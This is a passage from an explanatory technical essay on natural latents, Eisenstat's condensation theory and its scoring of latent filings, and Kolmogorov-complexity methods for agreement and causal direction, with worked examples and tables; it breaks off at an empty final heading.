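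In August 2026, *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* presented a new proof for two observables, with a large constant in its bound. Work with the AI model Fable reduced the constant to 698, and later versions reduced it to 517, with a proof checked in Lean, and then to 96. With this last constant, stochastic errors of 0.001 bits guarantee a deterministic latent with errors on the order of 0.1 bits. For the noisy copies, where $Z$ has stochastic redundancy errors of 0.211 bits, the bound guarantees nothing. The best constant is probably much smaller, because numerical searches in 2025 always found a deterministic latent whose error was within a factor of 2. The extension to more than two observables was unfinished when the new proof appeared.

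### What the guarantee depends on

Ann and Ben have to divide the world into the same two observables. Combining observables can create or remove the dependence that a latent explains, as is true of conditional independence in general, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one division over another. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts of the world that are separated in space or time, and it seems reasonable to expect that different observers could agree on those. The observers need to agree on only two such parts, not a complete list of observables.

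The two models also have to make the same predictions, and the error terms don't cover small differences between those predictions. Suppose Ann is certain that two random million-bit files are identical, while Ben thinks there is one chance in a thousand that they are unrelated. The divergence from Ann's distribution to Ben's is only 0.0014 bits. Ann's latent, the contents of the first file, is exactly natural under her probabilities. Under Ben's, knowing the second file leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the first. That is a small share of a million bits but far more than the 0.0014-bit divergence would suggest. One way around this is to replace entropy with program length, as a later section explains.

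Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a function from Ben's latent to Ann's exists. Ben might store the topic in a form that would take centuries to decode. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Some things people care about may not be natural latents, because no single observation comes close to revealing them.

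Natural latents are part of a larger program based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same concepts because of how the physical world is organized. An earlier theorem in the program concerned information that survives when we repeatedly redraw each variable given all the others. A critic objected that it needed infinitely many variables and so had no bearing on a concept like "window", since there are only finitely many windows. The theorem above avoids that objection because it needs just two observables and has explicit error terms. The critic also doubted that the approach could get from the energy of a gas to trees and windows. That doubt remains until someone identifies suitable observables for "window" and shows that the errors are small.

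Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is already common in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find recognizable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. They suggest that a system with limited bandwidth would tend to represent the smallest mediator, and that one with unreliable inputs would tend to track the largest redundant variable. These expectations are plausible, but the theorems don't establish them.

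Skeptics offer the alternative explanation that people and current AI systems converge because they learn from much the same material. The photographs and text used to train a network come from human instruments, at human scales, and reflect human decisions about what to record. This explanation is compatible with the theorem, which assumes shared observables without explaining why they are shared.

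Temperature is close to a natural latent for observers who see large chunks of gas, but not for an observer who sees only a few molecules at a time. The kinetic energy of a trillion molecules of a simple gas determines its temperature to about one part in a million, while that of ten molecules determines it only to within about 26%.

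## Can one score reward short codes and independence together?

Adding an unrelated coin flip to the three tokens as a fourth observable disqualifies the topic as a natural latent. An obvious repair is to state which observables each latent concerns. Sam Eisenstat does this in *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) by giving every latent a **scope**, the set of observables it contributes to. The topic has scope {1, 2, 3}, and the coin flip gets its own latent with scope {4}.

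*Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) aims to explain why people and different neural networks learn representations that partly correspond. Its theory scores a set of latents by how much someone has to read to answer questions about the observables. Demski's review, *Condensation*, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it bears on. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The score is the amount of text fetched.

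### Counting the bits read

We write $\Lambda_S$ for the latent with scope $S$. If two latents have the same scope, we combine them into one. Three observables allow seven scopes, and most of them are usually empty. We call a choice of latents and scopes a filing. The only rule is that we must be able to rebuild each observable from the latents whose scopes include it.

To answer a question about a set $A$ of observables, we read every latent whose scope overlaps $A$. Each one costs its entropy given the latents with strictly larger scopes, meaning scopes that contain all of $S$ and something else. We always have those at hand, because if $S$ overlaps $A$, so does any set that contains $S$. The total is the **conditioned score**:

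$$\sigma(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_S \mid \text{latents with scopes strictly larger than } S).$$

Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which adds up the latents' separate entropies. Suppose we file the topic under {1, 2, 3} and the whole first token under {1}. A question about the first token has a simple score of 3 bits. Its conditioned score is 2 bits, because the token has only 1 bit of entropy once we know the topic. Demski's reason for conditioning is that a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to explain differential equations if the clerk always fetches the notebook on differential equations with it.

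Jan Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) compares three filings of the topic example. The table below lists them along with Ben's. The separate filing puts each token under its own scope and has no shared latents. The correct filing puts the topic under {1, 2, 3} and each token's word choice under that token's own scope. The misfiled version puts the topic under {2, 3}, so the scope {1} must hold the whole first token. Ben puts the first token under {1, 2, 3} and the word choices for the other two tokens under {2} and {3}.

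| Question about | Fewest bits possible | Separate | Correct | Misfiled | Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **3** |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 3 | **4** | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 3 | **4** |
| All three | 4 | **6** | 4 | **5** | 4 |

The bold figures are above the minimum. (Token 3 behaves like token 2.) Only the correct filing reaches the minimum for every question. The explicit code had the same length for Ben's latent as for Ann's because it covers only the question about all three tokens. Answering the question about the second token alone takes an extra bit with Ben's filing, because we have to read which word came first.

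### Where the extra reading comes from

The score is at least $H(X_A)$, the joint entropy of the observables in the question. We can split any amount above that into two parts, as we did for the code excess. Let $R_A$ be all the latents we read.

1. List the latents in $R_A$ so that each comes after every latent with a larger scope. By the chain rule, $H(R_A)$ is the sum of each latent's entropy given everything before it on the list.
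2. The score conditions each latent only on those with larger scopes, so it is at least $H(R_A)$. The difference is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which we'll call $D_A$. It runs from the true joint distribution of the latents we read to the distribution in which each depends directly only on those with larger scopes.
3. $R_A$ determines the observables in the question, so $H(R_A) = H(X_A) + H(R_A \mid X_A)$.
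4. Putting these together gives

$$\sigma(A) - H(X_A) = D_A + H(R_A \mid X_A).$$

The first term measures dependence among the latents that the larger scopes don't explain, and the second measures uncertainty about the latents once we know the answer to the question. The misfiled topic shows the first kind of waste. When someone asks about tokens 1 and 2, we read the topic under {2, 3} and then read it again as part of the first token. These latents are dependent, but neither scope contains the other, so we can't use one latent to shorten the code for the other. Ben's filing shows the second kind. The second token doesn't determine the first, so when someone asks about token 2, one of the bits we read is irrelevant.

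Suppose we file a single latent $\Lambda$ under all the observables, and each observable under its own scope. For a question about all the observables, the score is the length of the explicit code, and the gap is $TC(X \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda \mid X)$. For a question about $X_i$ alone, the gap is the redundancy error, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$. This filing therefore scores well on every question only if the latent both mediates and is redundant, which is a stronger condition than having a short code.

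### What a perfect filing fixes

A filing is perfect if $\sigma(A) = H(X_A)$ for every question. Both terms of the gap then have to be zero, which comes to two conditions:

- Each observable determines every latent whose scope includes it.
- Once we know the latents with larger scopes, each latent is independent of all the others, apart from those with scopes inside its own.

We can tell whether a filing is perfect by checking only the questions about single observables and the question about all of them together. Checking the first group establishes the first condition, and checking the full question establishes the second, because $D_A$ is never larger for a subset of the observables than for all of them.

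A perfect simple score is harder to achieve because it requires all the latents to be independent. Suppose the two animal words remain equally likely, but a tool is a hammer 90% of the time. Choosing a word then takes 1 bit for animals and 0.469 bits for tools, so a variable that records the choice can't be independent of the topic. The conditioned score can still be perfect.

Suppose Ben and another person each have a perfect filing of the same observables. By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, for any scope $S$, what one has filed under $S$ and the scopes that contain it is a function of what the other has filed there. The proof extends the argument that every mediator determines every redundant variable. For $S$ = {1, 2}, we write $N$ for everything Ben has filed under scopes that include both 1 and 2.

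1. Ben's filing is perfect, so $X_1$ alone determines $N$, and so does $X_2$.
2. Ann can rebuild $X_1$ from her latents about $X_1$, and $X_2$ from her latents about $X_2$. Either group of her latents therefore determines $N$.
3. Her filing is perfect too, so these groups are independent once we know the latents they share, which are those about both $X_1$ and $X_2$.
4. Given the shared latents, $N$ is independent of itself, so it must be a function of them.

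For a larger scope, we repeat the last two steps with each further observable. Then we swap Ann's and Ben's roles to get the function in the other direction. If Ann and Ben have each filed a natural latent under all the observables, there are no larger scopes, and the theorem reduces to the uniqueness of natural latents.

The agreement covers all the latents at and above a scope taken together, so the latents at that scope alone can differ. One person may assign the whole first token to {1}, while another assigns only its choice of word. These are different variables, but both people can recover the same token by using the topic as well.

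This leaves part of the scrambled-latents problem unsolved. If every observable reveals a document's topic, language, tense and formality, then all four have the same scope, and any scrambling of them is just as good a latent. Different scopes help only partly. Suppose every word shows the language and only verbs show the tense. Any two perfect filings then agree on the language. But under the verbs, one person could file the tense and another could file whether the tense bit matches the language bit. These score the same because, given the language, each determines the other. Condensation therefore identifies the language on its own, but the tense only in combination with the language.

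### Natural latents inside a condensation

A natural latent, in the sense of Wentworth and Lorell, always gives a good filing. If its mediation error and redundancy errors are each at most $\epsilon$ bits, we can file it under all the observables, with a copy of each observable under its own scope. The gap for any question is then at most $2\epsilon$.

In the other direction, a perfect filing doesn't guarantee a natural latent over all the tokens, because a filing can have several layers. Suppose a document has two sentences of two tokens each. All four tokens share a topic, and each sentence has its own setting, indoors or outdoors. Each token reveals the topic, its sentence's setting and one further bit of its own, so there are eight possible words. No natural latent covers all four tokens, because a single token doesn't reveal the other sentence's setting, and the tokens within a sentence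 are still dependent given only the topic. But a perfect filing exists, which puts the topic under {1, 2, 3, 4}, the settings under {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the remaining bits under single tokens.

We can extract a latent for any group of observables by collecting everything whose scope includes at least two of them. If no question has a gap above $\epsilon$, this collection mediates between the observables in the group with an error of at most $\epsilon$. If we leave out any one observable, the rest still determine the collection to within $\epsilon$ bits. The collection is called a weak natural latent because this condition is weaker than ordinary redundancy, which requires each observable to determine the latent by itself.

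For tokens 1, 2 and 3, the collection consists of the topic and the first sentence's setting. Any two of the three tokens determine both, but token 3 alone gives no information about the setting, so the latent is only weakly natural. For tokens 1 and 2, the same collection is natural in the ordinary sense. For tokens 1 and 3, the collection is just the topic, which is also natural.

These cases differ in whether any latents cover several members of the group but not all of them. If such latents add almost nothing to the latents that cover the whole group, those covering the whole group form an approximate natural latent. One condensation can therefore contain many natural latents, each for a different group of observables.

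### When no filing is perfect

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ again be fair coin flips, with $X_3 = X_1 \text{ xor } X_2$. Every pair is independent, so only a constant can be computed from each of two different variables alone. In a perfect filing, only the single scopes can therefore hold any information, and each must hold its entire observable. Answering a question about all three then takes 3 bits, although 2 would be enough.

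Other filings move the extra bit to a different question. For example, we can file $X_1$ under {1, 3} and $X_2$ under {2, 3}, and rebuild $X_3$ from both. A question about all three variables then takes 2 bits, as does a question about any pair, but a question about $X_3$ alone also takes 2 bits, one more than it should. We could just as well rebuild $X_1$ or $X_2$ from the other two.

Demski traces failures like this to negative **interaction information**. In a perfect filing, entropies add up like areas in a Venn diagram, because the entropy of any set of observables is the total size of the latents that overlap it. For three observables, the region in the middle has size

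$$I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2 \mid X_3).$$

In the topic example, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the entropy of the topic. For the xor variables, it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which cannot be the entropy of a latent because entropy is never negative.

Positive areas don't guarantee a perfect filing either. The two noisy copies have a shared area of 0.320 bits and a private area of 0.680 bits each, but they have no perfect filing because they have no natural latent. The table gives the gap, in bits, for the candidates from earlier. In every row except the first, the candidate is filed under {1, 2} and the copies under their own scopes.

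| Filing | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, no shared latent | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Generator $Z$ | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.258 |
| Lopsided latent | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.114 |
| Copy of $X_1$ | 0 | 0.680 | 0 |

The best filing here depends on how often people ask each question. If they ask all three equally often, filing the copies separately is best. If they nearly always ask about both, a copy of $X_1$ is best. But $Z$, the variable that generated the data, never has the best conditioned score, because the lopsided latent does better on every question. The lopsided latent is never best either, because however often people ask each question, either a copy of $X_1$ or a copy of $X_2$ does better on average.

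### Is reading the right thing to charge for?

When a perfect filing exists, it is best whatever questions people ask. Otherwise, the best filing depends on the questions and on the rule for reading, and Demski considers that rule artificial. He thinks the results depend on assuming that several questions can arrive at once and that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. He finds both assumptions hard to justify except by the results they produce.

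He also explains why we can't drop them. If the clerk may choose which notebooks to fetch, the way to minimize reading is to write a separate, fully compressed answer to every possible question, which leaves no reason to have shared concepts. He suggests penalizing storage as well as reading.

In the topic example, separate answers to all seven questions take 19 bits of storage, and the correct filing takes 4. Both let us answer every question with minimal reading, so even a small weight on storage favors the correct filing. For the xor variables, separate answers take 11 bits of storage and allow minimal reading, while the filing that derives $X_3$ takes 2 bits but sometimes requires reading an extra bit. The best choice depends on the relative weights of storage and reading. Adding storage to the score would therefore replace the artificial rule where a perfect filing exists, but it wouldn't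 settle which choice is best where none exists.

Demski's other main criticism is that condensation ignores computation, so encrypting the topic wouldn't change the score. The theory also lacks a method for finding a good filing. Checking every scope becomes impractical because the number of possible scopes doubles with each observable and passes a million at twenty observables. Kirchner has computed the score for features from small language models, using correlations to assign the scopes, and a later section covers the results.

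People seem to organize information so that they can answer common questions without reading all of it. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) gives the examples of checking for a minus sign to see whether a number is negative, and reading a title and abstract to find a paper's topic. A compressed file usually doesn't allow this, since we have to decompress it before we can look anything up. This habit supports including the amount we read in the score, though it doesn't support the exact rule about tags.

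### Latents that need several observations

Perfect condensation also requires that a single observable reveal every latent that concerns it, which is rarely true. Suppose there are twenty noisy copies of $Z$ instead of two, each still wrong 10% of the time. We file $Z$ under all twenty and each copy under its own scope. A question about one copy has a gap of 0.469 bits, as before. But any ten copies almost determine $Z$, so a question about ten has a gap of only 0.003 bits, compared with 4.3 bits without $Z$. $Z$ is therefore very useful here, even though the score for single copies is still poor.

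Eisenstat's survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), proposes a weaker standard that accepts this filing. An **almost perfect condensation** has a limited number of latents and meets two conditions, with an error $\epsilon$ and a whole number $k$:

- **Reconstruction:** if a set of observables includes more than $k$ members of a scope, it determines the latents at and above that scope to within $\epsilon$ bits.
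- **Markov:** take two groups of latents such that each group includes everything with a larger scope than any of its members. Given the latents they share, the groups have at most $\epsilon$ bits of mutual information.

The twenty copies meet the reconstruction condition with $k = 9$ and $\epsilon = 0.003$, and they meet the Markov condition exactly.

These conditions don't mention code length, and Eisenstat asked how they relate to the scores. The decomposition of the gap shows that a low score implies both conditions, with $k = 0$. If the gap is at most $\delta$ for every question, then $H(R_A \mid X_A)$ is at most $\delta$, so any question that overlaps a scope determines the latents at and above that scope to within $\delta$ bits. The dependence in the Markov condition is part of $D_A$ for the question about everything, so it is also at most $\delta$.

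The converse fails, as the twenty copies show, because the reconstruction condition makes no promise about a question that includes only one of them. To get a low score from the conditions, we need a stronger form of reconstruction. The observables in the question must determine the latents at and above each of the smallest scopes we read, meaning those with no other scope we read inside them. If there are $r$ of these among the $\ell$ latents we read, and all the errors are at most $\epsilon$, then

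$$\sigma(A) - H(X_A) \le (\ell - 1 + r)\,\epsilon.$$

The $\ell - 1$ counts the places where unexplained dependence can enter, since the first latent on the list has nothing before it.

The weaker conditions are enough for useful agreement. Suppose Ann files $Z$ for the twenty copies, and Ben has some other filing that meets the Markov condition exactly. The first ten copies leave 0.0027 bits of uncertainty about $Z$, and so do the last ten. By the same argument as before, Ben's latents that concern at least one copy from each half leave at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about $Z$, compared with a bound of 0.938 bits for two copies.

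Some of those latents might have little to do with $Z$. For instance, Ben may have one that concerns only copies 10 and 11. We can exclude it by adding a third group of ten copies that contains neither of these and keeping only the latents that concern all three groups. This adds another 0.0027 bits to the bound. Eisenstat's general theorem removes unwanted latents in the same way, one step at a time, and the limit on the number of latents keeps the total error from becoming large.

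Whether Ann's latents match Ben's one to one depends on how much the scopes within each filing overlap. A filing is **well-separated** if, for any two scopes that aren't single observables, at least one contains more than $k$ observables that the other lacks. According to Eisenstat, if two almost perfect condensations are both well-separated, their latents pair off, and each approximately determines its partner. If only one is well-separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one is still a function of a small set of latents in the other, up to a small error.

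Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observable is the sum of rolls of two different dice, and each die contributes to many observables. A die's bias is a latent whose scope is the set of sums that include the die. For suitable parameters, the biases form an almost perfect condensation, as long as no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of sums. Eisenstat finds the example somewhat artificial and would like better ones. He is also dissatisfied with the definition, which uses the same $\epsilon$ for several quantities that have no obvious reason to share a bound.

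### Structure at every scale

The number of observables is a poor measure of information when they have positions in space. Suppose the observables are the colors of points in an image and a latent describes the rough shape of a region. A hundred points close together reveal less about the shape than a hundred scattered ones. *Research directions in condensation* suggests requiring instead that every point in the scope lie within some distance of a point we have measured. The agreement argument still works, but someone has to choose the distance, and Eisenstat would prefer a choice that is approximately unique.

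The definition is harder to satisfy when latents describe large and small features of the same object. Suppose one latent describes the overall shape of a tree and another describes the details of a branch. To show that the tree's shape is a separate piece of information, we want to recover it from points that aren't on the branch. We can do this if the branch is small compared with the tree, but if it makes up a third of the tree, leaving it out may lose too much of the overall shape. The difficulty arises because the same number $k$ controls both how many points we need to recover a latent and how different two scopes must be.

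A random walk has structure at every scale. Suppose a position starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each of 100 steps. We can store a copy of the position at step 50 as a latent for all the steps. Given that position, the earlier and later halves of the walk are independent, so we can split each half in the same way and continue until the pieces are single steps. The Markov condition holds exactly, no matter where we split the walk.

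But the conditioned score is far from perfect. To answer a question about step 75, we have to read the position at step 50, and knowing the position at step 75 still leaves about 3.1 of the roughly 3.9 bits of uncertainty about the position at step 50. Two people who choose different cuts won't have matching latents either. If Ann's latent is the position at step 50 and Ben's is the position at step 51, Ben's leaves almost 1 bit of uncertainty about Ann's. If Ben also has a latent for step 49, the uncertainty falls to half a bit, because the positions at steps 49 and 51 determine the one between them whenever they differ. So a few of Ben's latents together nearly determine each of Ann's, though no single one does. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement we can expect.

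He raises the same question about the Ising model, a grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbors. Near a critical temperature, the grid forms large domains containing smaller islands, which contain still smaller ones, with no distinct levels of size. Physicists summarize such grids with coarse-grained variables, such as the majority direction in each block of sites, and they can choose the blocks and the summaries in different ways. Eisenstat wants to know what the agreement theorem implies about two such schemes, but his current conditions are probably too strict to apply to them.

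## Does the agreement hold for single objects, without probabilities?

The agreement results so far assume that Ann and Ben use the same joint distribution for the observables. The guarantee can fail if their distributions differ even slightly, as with the pair of million-bit files, where Ann was certain the files were identical and Ben was not. But Ann and Ben both have the files, so they could compare them. If we replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, we can define the dependence between two particular files without asking how probable they were.

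### What two strings have in common

The **algorithmic mutual information** of two strings is the number of bits we save by describing them together:

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y).$$

The strings are algorithmically independent if this is close to zero. Two identical random files of a million bits share about a million bits.

Identical strings can also share almost no information. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, imagine asking two people to write down 1,000 binary digits each. Both write the binary digits of π, which begin 110010010000111111. The match might look planned to someone who didn't recognize π, but a short program prints the string, so describing it twice adds only the length of that program, and the match could easily be a coincidence. A long match is evidence of a common origin only if the matching part is complex.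 *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proposes a rough test based on this idea, in which a correlation between two series counts as a sign of a causal link only if each series is complex on its own.

The amount shared also depends on what we already know. The genomes of two unrelated people have a great deal in common because both are human. Given a description $z$ of what human genomes share, the relevant quantity is

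$$I(x:y \mid z) = K(x \mid z) + K(y \mid z) - K(x,y \mid z),$$

and if this is still large, the two people may be relatives.

For long runs of independent draws from a simple distribution, the algorithmic and ordinary measures agree. A million pairs of noisy copies share about 320,000 bits, or 0.320 per pair. The measures can differ when the distribution itself takes many bits to describe. Suppose each of 1,000 coins has a 90% bias toward heads or tails, chosen at random, and two people each toss every coin 100 times and record the results. To someone who knows the biases, the two records are statistically independent. But either record reveals all the biases, so a description of both records needs to include the biases only once. Each record takes about 47,900 bits alone and the pair takes about 94,800, so the records share 1,000 bits.

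### Adding up the complexity of a graph

Taking minus the logarithm of a causal graph's product of probabilities gives a sum of code lengths, one for each variable given its parents. The **algorithmic Markov condition** is the same sum with program lengths:

$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n) \stackrel{+}{=} \sum_j K(x_j \mid pa_j^*).$$

Here $pa_j^*$ is the shortest program that prints the parents of $x_j$, and the plus sign means that the two sides may differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. (Conditioning on the parents themselves would add an error that grows with the logarithm of their length, because no general method can find the shortest program for a string.)

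Janzing and Schölkopf prove that this holds exactly when each string is independent of its non-descendants given $pa_j^*$. In part of the proof, they give each string a probability proportional to $2^{-K(x_j \mid pa_j^*)}$. The resulting distribution factors along the graph, so it has all the conditional independences that the graph implies, and they translate these back into statements about program lengths. The condition holds whenever a short program computes each string from its parents and its own input, and each input is independent of the others. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) proves that the standard rules for deriving one conditional independence from others also work for strings, up to a logarithmic error.

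We can now restate the identity for the code excess. If a latent string $\lambda$ is the only parent of every observable, and $x$ stands for all the observables together, then

$$K(\lambda) + \sum_i K(x_i \mid \lambda^*) - K(x) \stackrel{+}{=} \Big[\sum_i K(x_i \mid \lambda^*) - K(x \mid \lambda^*)\Big] + K(\lambda \mid x^*).$$

This follows because $K(\lambda) + K(x \mid \lambda^*)$ and $K(x) + K(\lambda \mid x^*)$ both equal $K(\lambda, x)$ up to a constant. The bracketed term is the unexplained dependence, and the last term is the information in the latent that is not contained in the data. For the coin records, a list of the biases takes 1,000 bits and the two records then take 46,900 bits each. The total is 94,800 bits, so the excess is close to zero. As before, using a copy of all the data as the latent also gives an excess close to zero.

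### Telling cause from effect

PC and GES can't distinguish $X \to Y$ from $Y \to X$, because the two graphs imply the same independences. Marx and Vreeken (2021) point out in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that the algorithmic Markov condition can't distinguish them either, since $K(x) + K(y \mid x^*)$ and $K(y) + K(x \mid y^*)$ are equal up to a constant.

Janzing and Schölkopf's solution is to measure the complexity of the distributions as well as the data. Suppose a city's altitude affects its temperature. One distribution describes the altitudes of cities, and another describes how temperature depends on altitude. The postulate of **independent mechanisms** is that neither distribution helps describe the other. It follows that if $X$ causes $Y$, the shortest descriptions of $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ together take no more bits, up to a constant, than those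 of $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$.

In their main example, $X$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $Y$ given $X$ is normally distributed with mean $m + sX$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $s$ is large enough, the distribution of $Y$ has two humps. To go from $X$ to $Y$, we describe a fair coin, which takes almost no bits, and then $m$, $s$ and $\sigma$. To go from $Y$ to $X$, we need the same three numbers to describe the humps, and then we have to describe how the probability that $X = 1$ rises with $Y$. This is an S-shaped curve centered on $m$, with a steepness set by $s/\sigma^2$. If each number takes 20 bits to state accurately enough, the totals are as follows.

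| Direction | Distribution of the cause, in bits | Distribution of the effect given the cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y$ | about 0 | 60 | 60 |
| $Y \to X$ | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The extra 40 bits repeat information about the humps. We could reject $Y \to X$ for this reason without considering the alternative, because a curve unrelated to the humps would be very unlikely to have exactly the right center and steepness. If the two parts match suspiciously in both directions, Janzing and Schölkopf reject both graphs and suspect a hidden common cause, a biased selection of cases or a feedback loop. An ordinary comparison of scores can't reject both graphs, since it always favors one of them.

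Sometimes the two directions are equally simple. In the clinic example, half the patients have influenza, and 80% of those have a fever. Half the patients also have a fever, and 80% of those have influenza. The numbers are the same both ways, so the postulate doesn't determine the causal direction. The same problem arises whenever the effect is a linear function of a normally distributed cause plus normally distributed noise.

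### How well do practical scores work?

*Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) identifies two obstacles to comparing the directions in this way. Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, and researchers have a sample instead of the true distribution. They usually substitute a two-part code that describes a model of the cause, the cause data, a model of the effect given the cause, and the effect data. The postulate doesn't mention data, but Marx and Vreeken show that including the data makes no difference on average. If the code uses the true distributions, the expected length of the data part is the joint entropy in both directions, so it cancels and leaves only the complexity of the distributions. But they warn that the model must be encoded separately from the data, since otherwise the difference between the directions may disappear.

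That difference is small. With 1,000 observations, it is worth using only about 5 bits for each parameter, by the $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ rule. In the two-hump example, the wrong direction then adds about 10 bits to a message thousands of bits long.

*Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (Budhathoki and Vreeken, 2017) uses the NML code length, also called stochastic complexity, for pairs of discrete variables. Its method, CISC, was tested on 95 pairs from the Tübingen benchmark, where the true causal direction is known. CISC was right for 67% of the pairs, including all 21 for which its confidence was highest. On the other 74 it was right about 58% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. It still did significantly better than earlier methods for discrete data. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) lists two MDL-based scores among the best methods for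 this kind of problem.

Whether this success supports the postulate is less clear. Suppose the code for $Y$ uses a separate set of probabilities for each value of $X$. These can match any frequencies exactly, so the data part is equally long in both directions and the choice depends only on NML's complexity terms. For two yes-or-no variables, those terms are smaller when the less evenly split variable is treated as the cause. If $X$ splits 1,000 cases into 900 and 100 while $Y$ splits them in half, the code for $X \to Y$ is 0.7 bits shorter, regardless of how the two are related. With a narrower family of models, the fit would also affect the choice, but the answer would then depend on whether the family can express the true mechanism.

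The postulate itself is also open to objection, because causes and mechanisms aren't always independent. For example, the human eye is most sensitive to wavelengths that are plentiful in sunlight, because it evolved in sunlight. Janzing and Schölkopf would say that the graph is missing a causal link from the light to the design of the eye. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the postulate hard to refute, because we can attribute any failure to a missing link. They accept that deriving the independence of mechanisms from their other assumptions would be circular, and they take it as a first principle.

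They are also uneasy about the complexity of a "true" distribution. If a coin's chance of heads is an uncomputable number, its distribution has infinite complexity, but if the chance is exactly $1/\pi$, the distribution is simple. Describing probabilities only to a fixed accuracy avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the accuracy.

### Natural latents for strings

Wentworth and Lorell's version of natural latents for strings also starts from program lengths. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, they fix a computer that prints each observable $x_i$ from a shared summary and some details specific to $x_i$. The two conditions are:

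- **Mediation:** the summary $\Lambda$ and all the details $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ are together within $\epsilon$ bits of the shortest input that lets the computer print every observable.
- **Redundancy:** for each observable separately, the summary $\Lambda'$ and the details $\varphi'_i$ are together within $\epsilon$ bits of the shortest input that lets the computer print $x_i$.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, the first by putting all the data in $\Lambda$ and the second by leaving $\Lambda'$ empty. But if $\Lambda$ satisfies the first and $\Lambda'$ satisfies the second, then $K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is small, so a short program computes $\Lambda'$ from $\Lambda$. The program's length depends on $\epsilon$ and on terms that grow only logarithmically with the complexity of the data. The proof follows the same steps as the one for random variables, in which information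 can be in two observables only if it is also in the mediator. If Ann and Ben each find a summary that satisfies both conditions, short programs can convert each summary into the other.

In the coin example, the list of biases satisfies both conditions. With it, each record takes 47,900 bits and the pair takes 94,800, both about the minimum. The theorem also resolves the disagreement about the two files. If the files are identical, their contents are a natural latent for both Ann and Ben, whatever probabilities they assigned beforehand. They must use the same computer, or add the bits needed to translate between their computers to $\epsilon$.

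The title refers to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", leaving the bartender to work out which features of the drink matter. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that the customer and bartender both sort the drinks they can see into groups, where each group has a natural latent and drinks in different groups are algorithmically independent. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because two drinks that share information must be in the same group. Real drinks all have something in common, at least that they are liquids in containers, so the customer and bartender first have to set aside the background knowledge they share, as we did with human genomes. Wentworth and Lorell don't work out what happens to the sorting when drinks in different groups are only approximately independent.

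A reader who reviewed the post noted that it has no rigorous examples of natural latents for strings, and suggested choosing a complicated function, applying it to long random inputs and treating its program as the latent for the outputs. This works only if the outputs reveal the program. Suppose the function takes 1,000-bit inputs and flips the bits at a fixed, randomly chosen set of positions. Describing the function takes about 1,000 bits, but its outputs are as random as its inputs and reveal nothing about those positions, so the program is not a natural latent. The coin records avoid this problem because each one is long enough to reveal the biases.

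### Condensation for strings

Natural latents for strings also require every observable to reveal the whole summary. Condensation would remove this limitation, but its version for strings is unfinished, and *Research directions in condensation* leaves it for a later installment.

Jeremy Gillen describes a simple version in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*. A main program has access to a list of other strings, and together they print all the observations. To score a question about some of the observations, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still prints those observations correctly, then add up the lengths of what remains. For an image of two red squares on black, there might be one string for the idea of a red square and one for each particular square. A question about a whole square then scores nearly optimally, but a question about a single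 pixel in it scores badly because it needs the same strings.

Gillen points out that this version fails when the observations are small. Take 1,000 random bits, each with a 70% chance of being 1. We would like the main program to record the 70% and a separate string to record each bit. But a string can't be shorter than one bit, so the strings take at least 1,000 bits, while the best code for the data takes about 881. He reports a fix by Eisenstat, in which the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings, and a string with probability $p$ counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits. A 1 then takes 0.51 bits and a 0 takes 1.74. This brings probabilities back, although now they are part of the description and needn't be true of the world.

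A more detailed sketch adapts the reconstruction and Markov conditions of almost perfect condensation, again with program length in place of entropy. Its argument for agreement covers only two arrangements of latents, and nobody has yet written out the general proof. Matching two people's latents one to one may require an extra assumption, such as that neither person has unnecessary latents. The argument could also use different definitions of conditional complexity. With the usual one, each step adds a logarithmic error, and the number of steps can grow with the number of latents.

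### What changes with a real compressor?

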